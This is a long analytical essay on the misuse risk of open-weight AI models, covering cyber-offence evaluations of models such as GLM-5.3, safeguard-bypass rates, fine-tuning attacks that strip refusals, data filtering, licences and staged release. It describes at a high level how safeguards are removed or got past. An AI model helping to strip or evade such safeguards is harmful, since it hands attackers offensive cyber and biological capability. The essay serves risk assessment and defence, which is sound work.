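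The second test used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. A model may also stall because it can't keep a long plan going, even if it has the hacking skill.

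That is the source of AISI's range of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap has probably narrowed, but it is uncertain by how much, because the two ranges overlap and come from few models. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These costs will deter few attackers, and a public institute can easily afford them when testing models as shipped.

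CAISI similarly estimated that GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. GLM-5.2 was still well behind the best closed models of its time. ExploitBench, a test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21% of the available points, against 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model.

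CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests to measure their full ability. The public versions may refuse such work, so the scores may understate how much an open model adds for an attacker who cannot get the same help from a hosted one.

In July the two institutes also jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 earned 32% of the points on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same test. It produced no exploit that gave the attacker full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. But it completed the simulation "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody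 has given it access. Many small firms and some ministries probably have such networks.

### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared. In September, Anthropic claimed that an open model had matched it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's new model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can. It also reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's own models. The result for Anthropic's models covers only the techniques that Anthropic tried, and Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards three months earlier.

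According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. The success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If every attempt were independent of the others, the standard error of that difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, would be

√(2 × 0.129 × 0.871 ÷ 410) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points,

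where 0.129 is the success rate of both models together. Two equally good models would differ by at least 1.5 points about half the time. The 95% margin of error is 4.6 points either way, so the results fit anything from a three-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a six-point lead for Mythos Preview.

But the attempts are not independent. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so 410 attempts presumably means ten at each. A model that succeeds at a task once is likely to succeed again, so the tenth attempt adds little information. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (10 − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike the attempts at one task are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always succeed or fail together. If ρ is 0.5, which is only a guess, the factor is 5.5. We then learn as much from the 410 attempts about how a model would do on new tasks as we would from 75 independent ones, and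 the margin of error grows to about 11 points.

That is too pessimistic, because both models faced the same tasks. A hard task lowers both scores, and much of its effect disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. If the two models' success rates across tasks had a correlation of 0.8, the margin would be closer to six points. Calculating it exactly requires each model's successes on each task.

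The difference could exceed chance only if we care about these 41 tasks alone and each model almost always succeeds or almost always fails at any given one (ρ above roughly 0.9). Repeated attempts would then make the result precise enough to show that Mythos Preview is ahead on this test, by 0.6 of a task out of 41. The test still gives no good evidence that Mythos Preview is the better model. It also doesn't establish that the two are equal, since a six-point lead on a success rate of 14% would matter.

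How the successes are spread across tasks also matters to an attacker. A 12% success rate could mean that GLM-5.3 solves five tasks every time and the other 36 never, in which case retrying is useless. It could also mean that the model solves each task about one time in eight, in which case ten attempts would give an attacker a 73% chance of a working exploit for any given flaw.

Rates from different testers are not comparable. In the joint British and American test, the best closed models gained full control on about half the tasks, compared with the 14% that Anthropic recorded for Mythos Preview, presumably because the models, settings or definitions differed. According to its evaluation notes, Z.ai uses another method, crediting GLM-5.3 with an ability if the model shows it in any of three runs at a task.

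On Anthropic's internal test, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6% for Mythos Preview and zero for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The gap between four successes and six is not meaningful, but the zero scores of two other strong open models suggest that GLM-5.3 was a considerable advance for open-weight models. Researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer. This took a day of the model's work and less than an hour of a person's time. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40.

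Tom's Hardware is sceptical of the report because Anthropic sells closed models, was preparing to list its shares and has called for regulation, so it gains if people regard open models as dangerous. The article adds that running the full GLM-5.3 without safeguards takes an enormous amount of computing power. That will stop hobbyists, but a criminal group can rent a server. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to look for independent results.

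CAISI tested GLM-5.3 in September and, as Kumari reports, put it about four months behind the best American models. Since GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview, this agrees with Anthropic's finding that the two models are close. The security firm Irregular ran its own simulations in October. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, and refused none of the 13. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

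Irregular also tested the model's ability to find flaws in open-source code. Code that the model recalled from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, so the model may have recognised some flaws it had already seen. This casts some doubt on the 84.5 that Z.ai reports for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes as a test of finding known flaws. But memory cannot explain the new browser flaws that Anthropic's researchers found with the model.

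The tests differ in how far they imitate an attacker:

| Tester and model | Refusals removed | Dangerous skills added | Comparison with closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss | Yes | Yes | Below o3 in cyber and most biology tests |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | No | No | Level with models 4 to 7 months older |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | No | No | Level with a model 4 months older in cyber |
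| Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 | Yes, when testing safeguards | None reported | Close to Mythos Preview, about 4 months older |

Only OpenAI's study includes the whole third step, and it covers by far the weakest of these models. For GLM-5.3 the omission may matter less than it seems, because Axios reports that Z.ai itself trained the model to find software flaws. It is not known whether an attacker could make the model much better at this, but a worst-case study could show it.

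### Biology and the limits of written tests

Nobody can run the biological equivalent of a simulated network attack, so testers rely on written questions and hope the answers are a guide to laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, checked this directly. In the summer of 2025, they randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic material. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading AI models.

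Four people in the group with AI (about 5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, against five (6.6%) in the group without it. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI having halved the success rate or doubled it. The researchers also pooled results across the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in a few weeks. It also suggests that a model can do very well on written biology questions without being much help in the laboratory. It does not rule out a modest benefit, which could matter if many people tried. It provides no evidence about the models of 2026 or about trained biologists, who may get more out of a model because they know what to ask. A developer that wants to publish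 a much stronger model should not cite this trial as proof that publication is safe.

### Marginal risk and the sum of small steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that studies should measure marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. An open model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if a web search explains it equally well. They propose that anyone who claims a danger should identify the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, give evidence of what the models add, consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state the remaining assumptions. They found that most of the existing studies they assessed left out several of these steps. Tse and colleagues think that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically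 with what people can do without them.

This approach avoids blaming a model for information that is already public, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get from the hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. The comparison is fair if attackers can do that easily, but if the provider's filters and account checks mostly keep them from using the hosted model's full ability, an equally capable open model adds a great deal. The baseline also varies between attackers. A well-funded intelligence service may have its own tools, so GLM-5.3 adds less for it than for a small criminal gang.

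Small increases also add up, because each published open model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that ten releases each raise the best open score on some dangerous test by three points. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the score ends up 30 points higher. Something like this was happening in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3 scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench but still built no full exploit, so its developer could reasonably have called it a small step. GLM-5.3 was a larger step a few weeks later.

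OpenAI's researchers accept this objection and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, so that a series of releases does not reach a dangerous level through small increases. The marginal argument still holds for a single decision. Once GLM-5.3 is public, withholding an equally capable model protects almost nobody and leaves recipients with fewer suppliers to choose from. It is a mistake to apply the same reasoning to a policy covering many releases. A developer or regulator can avoid this mistake by comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of January 2025, as well as the current one, and by setting a level of ability above which comparison with existing models is no longer enough to decide whether to release.

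### From test results to a decision

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which is meant to turn such considerations into a decision. Z.ai has an interest in the outcome because it publishes the kind of model that the framework covers, but some of the content runs against that interest. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests with malicious fine-tuning necessary, and they say that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

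They assess a release on four dimensions. "Deployment environment" is where people will run the model and under what oversight, and open weights could be run anywhere. "Threat source" is who or what could cause harm, including accidents as well as the four kinds of user described above. "Enabling capability" is what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do after altering it. "Societal resilience" is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example by repairing software quickly or checking orders for synthetic DNA. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than the fourth can absorb.

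The result places the model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that somebody has altered maliciously, and the developer may publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, and the developer should restrict or stage the release, for instance by hosting the model or admitting only vetted users.
- In the red zone, the model has crossed a defined line, such as one for cyber offence or biological threats, and the developer should suspend the release until it has reassessed the model.

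The choice between green and yellow depends partly on how durable a model's safeguards are, because after publication the developer has little else to prevent misuse. The developer cannot recall a published model by reclassifying it as red, and Tse and colleagues accept that others then have to deal with the consequences.

The framework gives no formula for weighing the four dimensions and relies on an overall judgement. Two honest assessors could therefore place the same model in different zones, and a developer eager to publish could convince itself that release is justified. The framework cites GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published after a delay for safety testing, as an example of good practice but does not name the model's zone. An outside body could at least check the worst-case tests behind such a judgement.

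Tse and colleagues also scale testing to the model's distance from the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them gets the most intensive evaluation, and one well below them gets lighter measures. This saves effort, but the best closed models keep improving. A model "well below" them in late 2027 may be better at attacking networks than any model was in 2026, so a model that is already dangerous in absolute terms should get careful testing however far it is behind the best closed models.

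Differences in societal resilience create a problem for the smaller states that open weights are supposed to help. Tse and colleagues write that the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. A provider of hosted access can allow for this by opening its service in one country before the next, but published weights reach every country at once. If Z.ai judges resilience by a country with a large cyber-defence agency, it may put a model in the green zone even though a small ministry with unrepaired software and two security staff faces the same attackers. It would be more prudent to judge resilience by the least prepared places where the harm could fall.

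## What limits misuse once weights are public

After publication, a developer can no longer filter requests or close accounts. The remaining limits on misuse are the safeguards built into the weights, the licence, and the obstacles other people put in the way of an attack. Researchers have tested the built-in safeguards much more thoroughly since 2024. Most of these safeguards fail against anyone willing to retrain the model, though removing dangerous material from the data before training works fairly well for biology.

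### Refusal training

A developer first trains a model to predict text, then usually trains it further on examples of good behaviour, including refusals of dangerous requests. This second stage changes how the model uses its knowledge much more than it changes the knowledge itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, cites Jain and others, who argue that such training often leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a "wrapper" on top. Anyone who has the weights can remove this wrapper with further training.

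*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the safeguards of 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, withstood nine kinds of tampering. The researchers searched for the most damaging settings in each case. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a compliant model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker.

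For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no extra defences, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. A few trials on larger models gave similar results, with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 reaching 0.93. None of these models is close to GLM-5.3 in size, but OpenAI removed nearly all of gpt-oss-120b's refusals in its worst-case study, so there is little reason to expect bigger models to resist such attacks.

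Most people use a model without modifying it, and refusals still deter them. But some developers give their models very weak refusals. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before anyone had tampered with it.

### Training meant to resist tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) proposed a method called TAR, which repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during the developer's training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. Its inventors described it as the first method to withstand their rigorous testing.

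Other researchers soon disagreed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qi and others (2024) and Che and others (2025) found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's language less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Other defences have also proved weaker than claimed. Each step of hostile training adjusts the weights slightly after a batch of examples. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but inventors test the attacks they have thought of, and attackers can use others. Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier review of the field, note that the best defences last several hundred steps when other people test them.

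Tests from 2026 support the critics. TAR reduced the worst harmfulness score of an 8-billion-weight Llama model by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from 0.45 to about 0.18, even before any attack. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences of this general kind to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two damaged the Llama models so badly that the models did no better than guessing on MMLU-Pro, yet attackers could still make them comply with harmful requests.

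The best results came against a deliberately weak attack, with little training and few harmful examples. After some tuning, a method called Booster cut the score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score on another was still 0.41. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every version of the tuned defences scored at least 0.82. Such training may protect a careless customer whose data contains a few harmful examples, but a developer should not count on it to stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

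### Removing dangerous material before training

Filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch on the same text, with and without documents related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers used relatively harmless facts from the same fields, such as how certain viruses mutate, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

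The researchers had a language model compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. They treated any training document containing at least two of the terms as suspect. The stricter filter dropped all suspect documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed suspect documents to a small classifier that judged their content, and dropped only 4.96% of that phase's documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

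Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. On WMDP-Bio, a public test with four choices per question, a test-taker who always picks the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on subjects other than biology.

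The researchers then attacked the models by training them on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid those safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

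Ten thousand steps still takes little computing. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost, but they expect attackers to have more trouble finding good data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and collecting really hazardous material could be harder. If they are right, filtering is a serious obstacle for an amateur but a minor one for a state weapons programme, which already has the experts and the documents.

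Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing text. It removes facts from the model but leaves its ability to read and reason, so the model can use a scientific paper that somebody pastes into the question or a search tool finds. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert with the abstract and hard for one without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, trains the network to scramble its own processing of harmful subjects, and it stopped the models from using the abstracts. But no model withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

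O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can search for the dangerous text can also read it without a model. That is a good answer when a single abstract states the fact outright, but a weaker one when the task is to combine fifty papers or work out why an experiment failed. A strong model could save a novice months on such tasks, and their test did not cover them. Adding text to a filtered model also helps honest users, however. A veterinary institute can download the model, give it the institute's own papers and recover much of what the filter removed.

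Filtering training data works better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, which a filter can catch, whereas a willingness to comply with harmful requests does not depend on particular documents. Image models seem to have a similar problem. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that an image model trained without any unsafe images still produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time, presumably because it could combine harmless elements.

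Cyber skills may be the hardest case for filtering training data. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely linked as offensive hacking and defensive security. A model that has never read about software flaws cannot find them for a defender either, and finding them is the main reason a ministry would want GLM-5.3. Filtering is the best-tested safeguard for open weights and works in biology, but the open models of 2026 have made their most alarming progress in hacking.

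It is also unclear how well filtering will work on much larger models. Casper and colleagues point out that larger models may learn more from each document, so the few that slip through would matter more, and that a model might work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. A wider filter would catch more but throw away more useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when O'Brien's filter was set to catch 98% of the text on the target subject, only 44% of what it flagged was on that subject. On model size, however, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found that the performance gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects grew as models got larger, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. That experiment used accurate labels for all its data, which no developer has for the whole internet.

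Developers differ in what they filter from training data. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of the data for gpt-oss. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms for future training runs. Recipients should ask what a developer filtered and how it tested the result, since the filtering may not have targeted material about weapons.

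### Keeping abilities in separable parts

A developer that filters virology out of its training data cannot offer a vaccine laboratory a model that knows virology without training a second one. Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, tried to produce several versions of a model from one training run. They added a small module to each layer of the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trained on virology text, the virology modules always learned from it, while the rest of the network learned from it only part of the time. Deleting those modules then removed most of what the model knew about virology. A developer could publish the weights without the modules and host the complete model for vetted users.

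They tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They measured what remained after deletion by finding how much training an ordinary model needs to predict texts on the subject equally well. A score of 0.6 means that the reduced model is as good as an ordinary one 60% of the way through training. Some of the remaining ability comes from general command of language, so 0 is not a realistic target. With complete labels, the method roughly matched filtering and used a fifth of the compute needed to train five separate models. When half of the training data had no labels, it did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 against 0.85. Once a module has begun to specialise in a subject, it seems to absorb unlabelled text on that subject too.

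Roland and colleagues tested only a small attack. They retrained their models on about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect that a larger attack would recover part of the ability. Shilov and colleagues give better evidence of how much retraining such a separation can withstand. They confined biology to part of a small model with 254 million weights, deleted that part, and then retrained the model until it was as good at biology as one that had never lost the subject. This took 92 million tokens, the same as for a strictly filtered model. A model that had been made to forget biology after training, by an ordinary method, needed only 13 million.

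A developer would normally have to plan before training to keep hazardous knowledge separate from the rest of a model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts the separation on a finished mixture-of-experts model by moving hazardous knowledge into new experts and then cutting them out. In one set of tests, the remaining weights still accounted for more than 30 points of the model's biology score after the cut, and a clean-up step then removed those points. Other studies found that knowledge suppressed after training comes back easily, so anyone relying on this method should try hard to recover the knowledge from the cleaned-up model before publishing it.

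None of these methods has a track record on a leading model. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also accept that dangerous and useful abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly where they overlap, so the difficulty with cybersecurity remains.

### Weakening safeguards by accident

Most people who fine-tune a model don't want to remove its safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that training on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken them anyway, though less than malicious training does. This is probably because the new examples reward the model for answering but not for refusing. For example, a clinic that trains a model on thousands of helpful replies to patients may also make it more likely to answer someone who asks how to poison a person.

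Hossain and colleagues found the same effect in 2026. After harmless fine-tuning, an 8-billion-weight Llama model had an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. They chose the settings that did the most damage, so a typical customer would probably do less harm. Excluding unsafe material from the original training data doesn't guarantee safety either. In *No Safe Dose*, the image model trained without unsafe pictures went from 16.6% unsafe output to 25.3% after further training on safe pictures only.

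The firm or institute that did the fine-tuning is in the best position to notice the damage, as *SafeTune* (2026), a description of a software library for measuring and repairing such losses, points out. It should run the same tests before and after fine-tuning, on the exact version it will use, and compare the results. The tests should cover:

- harmful requests, including some worded to get round a refusal, in every language its users write in;
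- harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a repaired model may refuse too much;
- private details from the fine-tuning data, which the model may repeat to strangers;
- instructions hidden in documents or web pages, if the model can send messages, run programs or change records;
- the model's ability at the actual task, since a repair can reduce that as well.

A handful of questions is too few to test a model's safety. If a model responds safely to all of *n* randomly chosen harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). That limit is about 10% after 30 safe answers and 1% after 300. A small institute can write 300 requests, or borrow most of them from a public test, in a few days. It should run them again after each round of fine-tuning or compression and keep the previous version in case the new one fails.

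Repair tools exist, but SafeTune's guidance is based on models that were deliberately damaged under controlled conditions. SafeTune does not establish whether that guidance applies to a model that a stranger altered, or whether a repair survives repeated rounds of fine-tuning. A firm that starts from somebody else's fine-tuned version therefore needs to run the full set of tests and compare the results with the original model's.

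### Licences

A licence can forbid uses that the developer cannot prevent. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed adding such restrictions to AI licences and acknowledged that enforcement would be limited. The idea spread quickly, especially after the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted it. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) examined 77 clauses from seven licences and found that nearly all only prohibit a use.

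*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that about a fifth of the models it examined had a licence or separate policy restricting their use. Many others use standard open-source licences, which don't allow such restrictions. According to the paper, the Apache 2.0 licence grants such broad rights that a developer cannot add a use policy that binds downstream users.

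Licence restrictions also get lost as people build on a model. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from datasets through models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub, the main public library of software. AI-specific licences, which often prohibit uses such as surveillance, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. An application whose label omits the restriction may still be harmless, and its author may still be bound by the original terms, but the label won't warn the next developer who uses the code.

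The 4.2% does not cover models derived from other models, where the same thing can happen. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats a derived model that drops its parent's required use restrictions as a licence conflict. Derived models are widely used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads, and models altered at least twice account for 7%.

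Even an intact licence can't be enforced until somebody discovers the breach, identifies the person responsible and sues in a court with jurisdiction over them. That may work against a company with a reputation and assets to lose. It won't work against an anonymous criminal and is unlikely to deter a foreign ministry of defence. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) sensibly treats such licences as a way of establishing norms.

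Unclear terms of use can deter honest users without stopping people who ignore the law. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes speech models for Central Kurdish whose underlying weights came with a ban on commercial use. A Kurdish developer can download the models for research, but no court has settled whether a converted copy counts as a derivative work. A small firm that respects the law may therefore give up on such a model. Developers who want smaller language communities to benefit should state plainly which commercial uses and conversions they permit.

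### Measures outside the model

Download platforms can remove dangerous versions, and a licence gives them a reason to act without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face took down models related to Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023 and cited the licence of the underlying project. Takedowns mainly hinder casual users, though, because other copies survive. Platforms could also require more information from uploaders. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data in a form that software can read, according to *Don't Trust the Label*.

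Companies that rent out processors have some influence over how the largest models are used, because many attackers who want to run the full GLM-5.3 will have to rent a server. The rental company can check customers' identities, keep payment records and cut off a machine that victims report as the source of an attack. It normally can't tell whether a server is running a harmful request without reading customers' data, which would destroy the privacy that draws hospitals to such services. This control also weakens as models shrink, since a compressed copy of GLM-5.3 fits on a workstation and needs no rented server.

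Investigators would also like to trace an altered model to its origin. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses two situations. In one, a company secretly builds a paid service on a model whose licence forbids it. In the other, somebody serves an altered, harmful model while claiming it is the original. The second matters to any institute that uses a hosting company. Tracing from the outputs alone is unreliable because fine-tuning can erase the marks the original model leaves in its pictures. In 2024, the *Cheatsheet* reported no known robust watermark for text. A successful trace would identify the model, but investigators would still have to find out who used it.

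Repairing software works whichever model an attacker has, downloaded or stolen. It has become more urgent now that even the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash can turn publicly known flaws into a working attack within hours. Attackers can learn from a repair where the flaw was, so an organisation that installs updates once a month could be exposed for weeks to an attack that takes a day to build. Automatic updates shorten that time for ordinary computers. They are harder to use in hospitals and power stations, where a faulty update can stop equipment, and they cannot help with old systems whose makers no longer issue repairs. Those systems need to be cut off from the internet or replaced.

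In biology, DNA suppliers can provide a comparable barrier. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code usually has to order pieces of DNA. The supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a real laboratory with a reason to want them. This works even if the model that designed the sequence has no safeguards left. But a rejected customer can look for a supplier that does not screen, so the protection depends on the least careful supplier. Screening must also detect sequences altered to look unfamiliar, and it does not address attacks that need no custom DNA.

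### Documented misuse and laboratory demonstrations

The best-documented misuse of open models is the use of altered image generators to produce sexual images of children. The evidence for other kinds of harm is much thinner. For instance, the reported military use of Meta's models in China remains an allegation. Nearly everything known about the dangers of GLM-5.3 comes from laboratories, including the browser attack that Anthropic's researchers built and Irregular's simulated intrusions. These are good evidence of what the model can do, but no evidence of how often criminals use it. The tampering studies likewise show that people can remove safeguards, but not how many do so to cause harm.

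The lack of reported attacks using open models is weak evidence that there have been few. OpenAI and Anthropic can document misuse of their hosted models because they have the logs, whereas the developer of an open model has none. A hospital that discovers an intrusion sees stolen files and strange network traffic, but usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the attack code, let alone which model. The public record therefore makes hosted models look worse relative to open ones than they are.

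Suppose investigators correctly trace one in fifty attacks to the open model used and publish the finding. After 34 attacks, there would still be an even chance of no published reports (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.5). That chance would fall to 5% only after about 150 attacks (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The one-in-fifty rate is invented, and the true rate could be higher or lower. But if it is anywhere near that low, there could have been dozens of attacks even if none has been reported.

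A lack of reports is more informative about disasters. People would notice an engineered epidemic or a month-long blackout whatever tool had caused it, so it is reasonable to believe that open models have not led to many such events. This applies only to models that people have had time to misuse. GLM-5.3 appeared only in August 2026, and criminals may need months to build it into their methods.

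### Defences that smaller states lack

Safeguards built into the weights come with the file, so a small state receives the same ones as a large state, but they may work less well in its language. Casper and colleagues list extending data filtering across languages as an unsolved problem, and a developer that tests refusals only in English and Chinese may never learn that the model answers the same requests in Lao. A ministry or university can check for this cheaply with the tests described above, and should send the results to the developer before the next release.

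Small states are at a greater disadvantage with safeguards outside the model. A small state often has no download platform or major cloud computing provider under its own law, so it depends on foreign companies to act on its requests. Its courts can do little about licence breaches abroad. It can require screening of DNA orders, but its rules won't bind foreign suppliers, and an epidemic that starts in a country without screening can still cross its border. Domestic spending cannot close these gaps, so states need agreements with each other.

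Software repair is the gap that a small state can do most to close by itself. It may have only a few security staff for all its ministries and hospitals, and much of its software may be old. Even without its own leading model, it can keep a list of which systems can be reached from the internet, turn on automatic updates where a failure would be tolerable, replace software that no longer gets repairs, and share an emergency team with its neighbours. A vetted hosted model or a downloaded one can help that team find flaws faster, but the team still needs people with the authority and time to install the repairs.

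## Releasing a model in stages

A small state's computer emergency team needs time to patch software flaws before attackers have a model that can exploit them. Staged release is one way to provide that time. The developer gives a few users access first, then more, and in some cases publishes the weights at the end.

Waiting has a cost, because honest users go without the model or have to pay its developer for hosted access. The wait is worthwhile if it produces evidence that could change the next decision, or if defenders use it to prepare. Let *p* be the chance that a stage reveals a good reason to stop, *H* the harm that stopping would avoid, *B* the harm that defenders prevent by preparing in the meantime, and *C* the cost of the delay. The stage is worth having if

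*p* × *H* + *B* > *C*.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula helps to identify a delay that brings little or no benefit. If the developer will publish on a fixed date whatever it finds, *p* is zero. If defenders don't have the model, or can't install repairs before the weights are published, *B* is close to zero as well, and only the cost is left.

### What a stage must contain

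A developer should settle five things in writing before a stage starts:

- the group that gets access, and whether it gets answers, fine-tuning or the weights in a controlled setting;
- the question that the stage has to answer, such as whether outsiders can get past the filters;
- the measure that will answer it, for example the number of successful bypasses per hundred hours of expert effort;
- the stopping rule, meaning the result at which the developer will hold the release or go back a step;
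- the minimum length, before which the developer won't go on however good the early results look.

The early-access group has to suit what the developer wants to learn. Forty security teams can find many software flaws, but they reveal little about how the public would misuse a model. Even if they were a random sample of future customers and none misused the model, the true rate of misuse could still be about 7%. Vetted companies are far from a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

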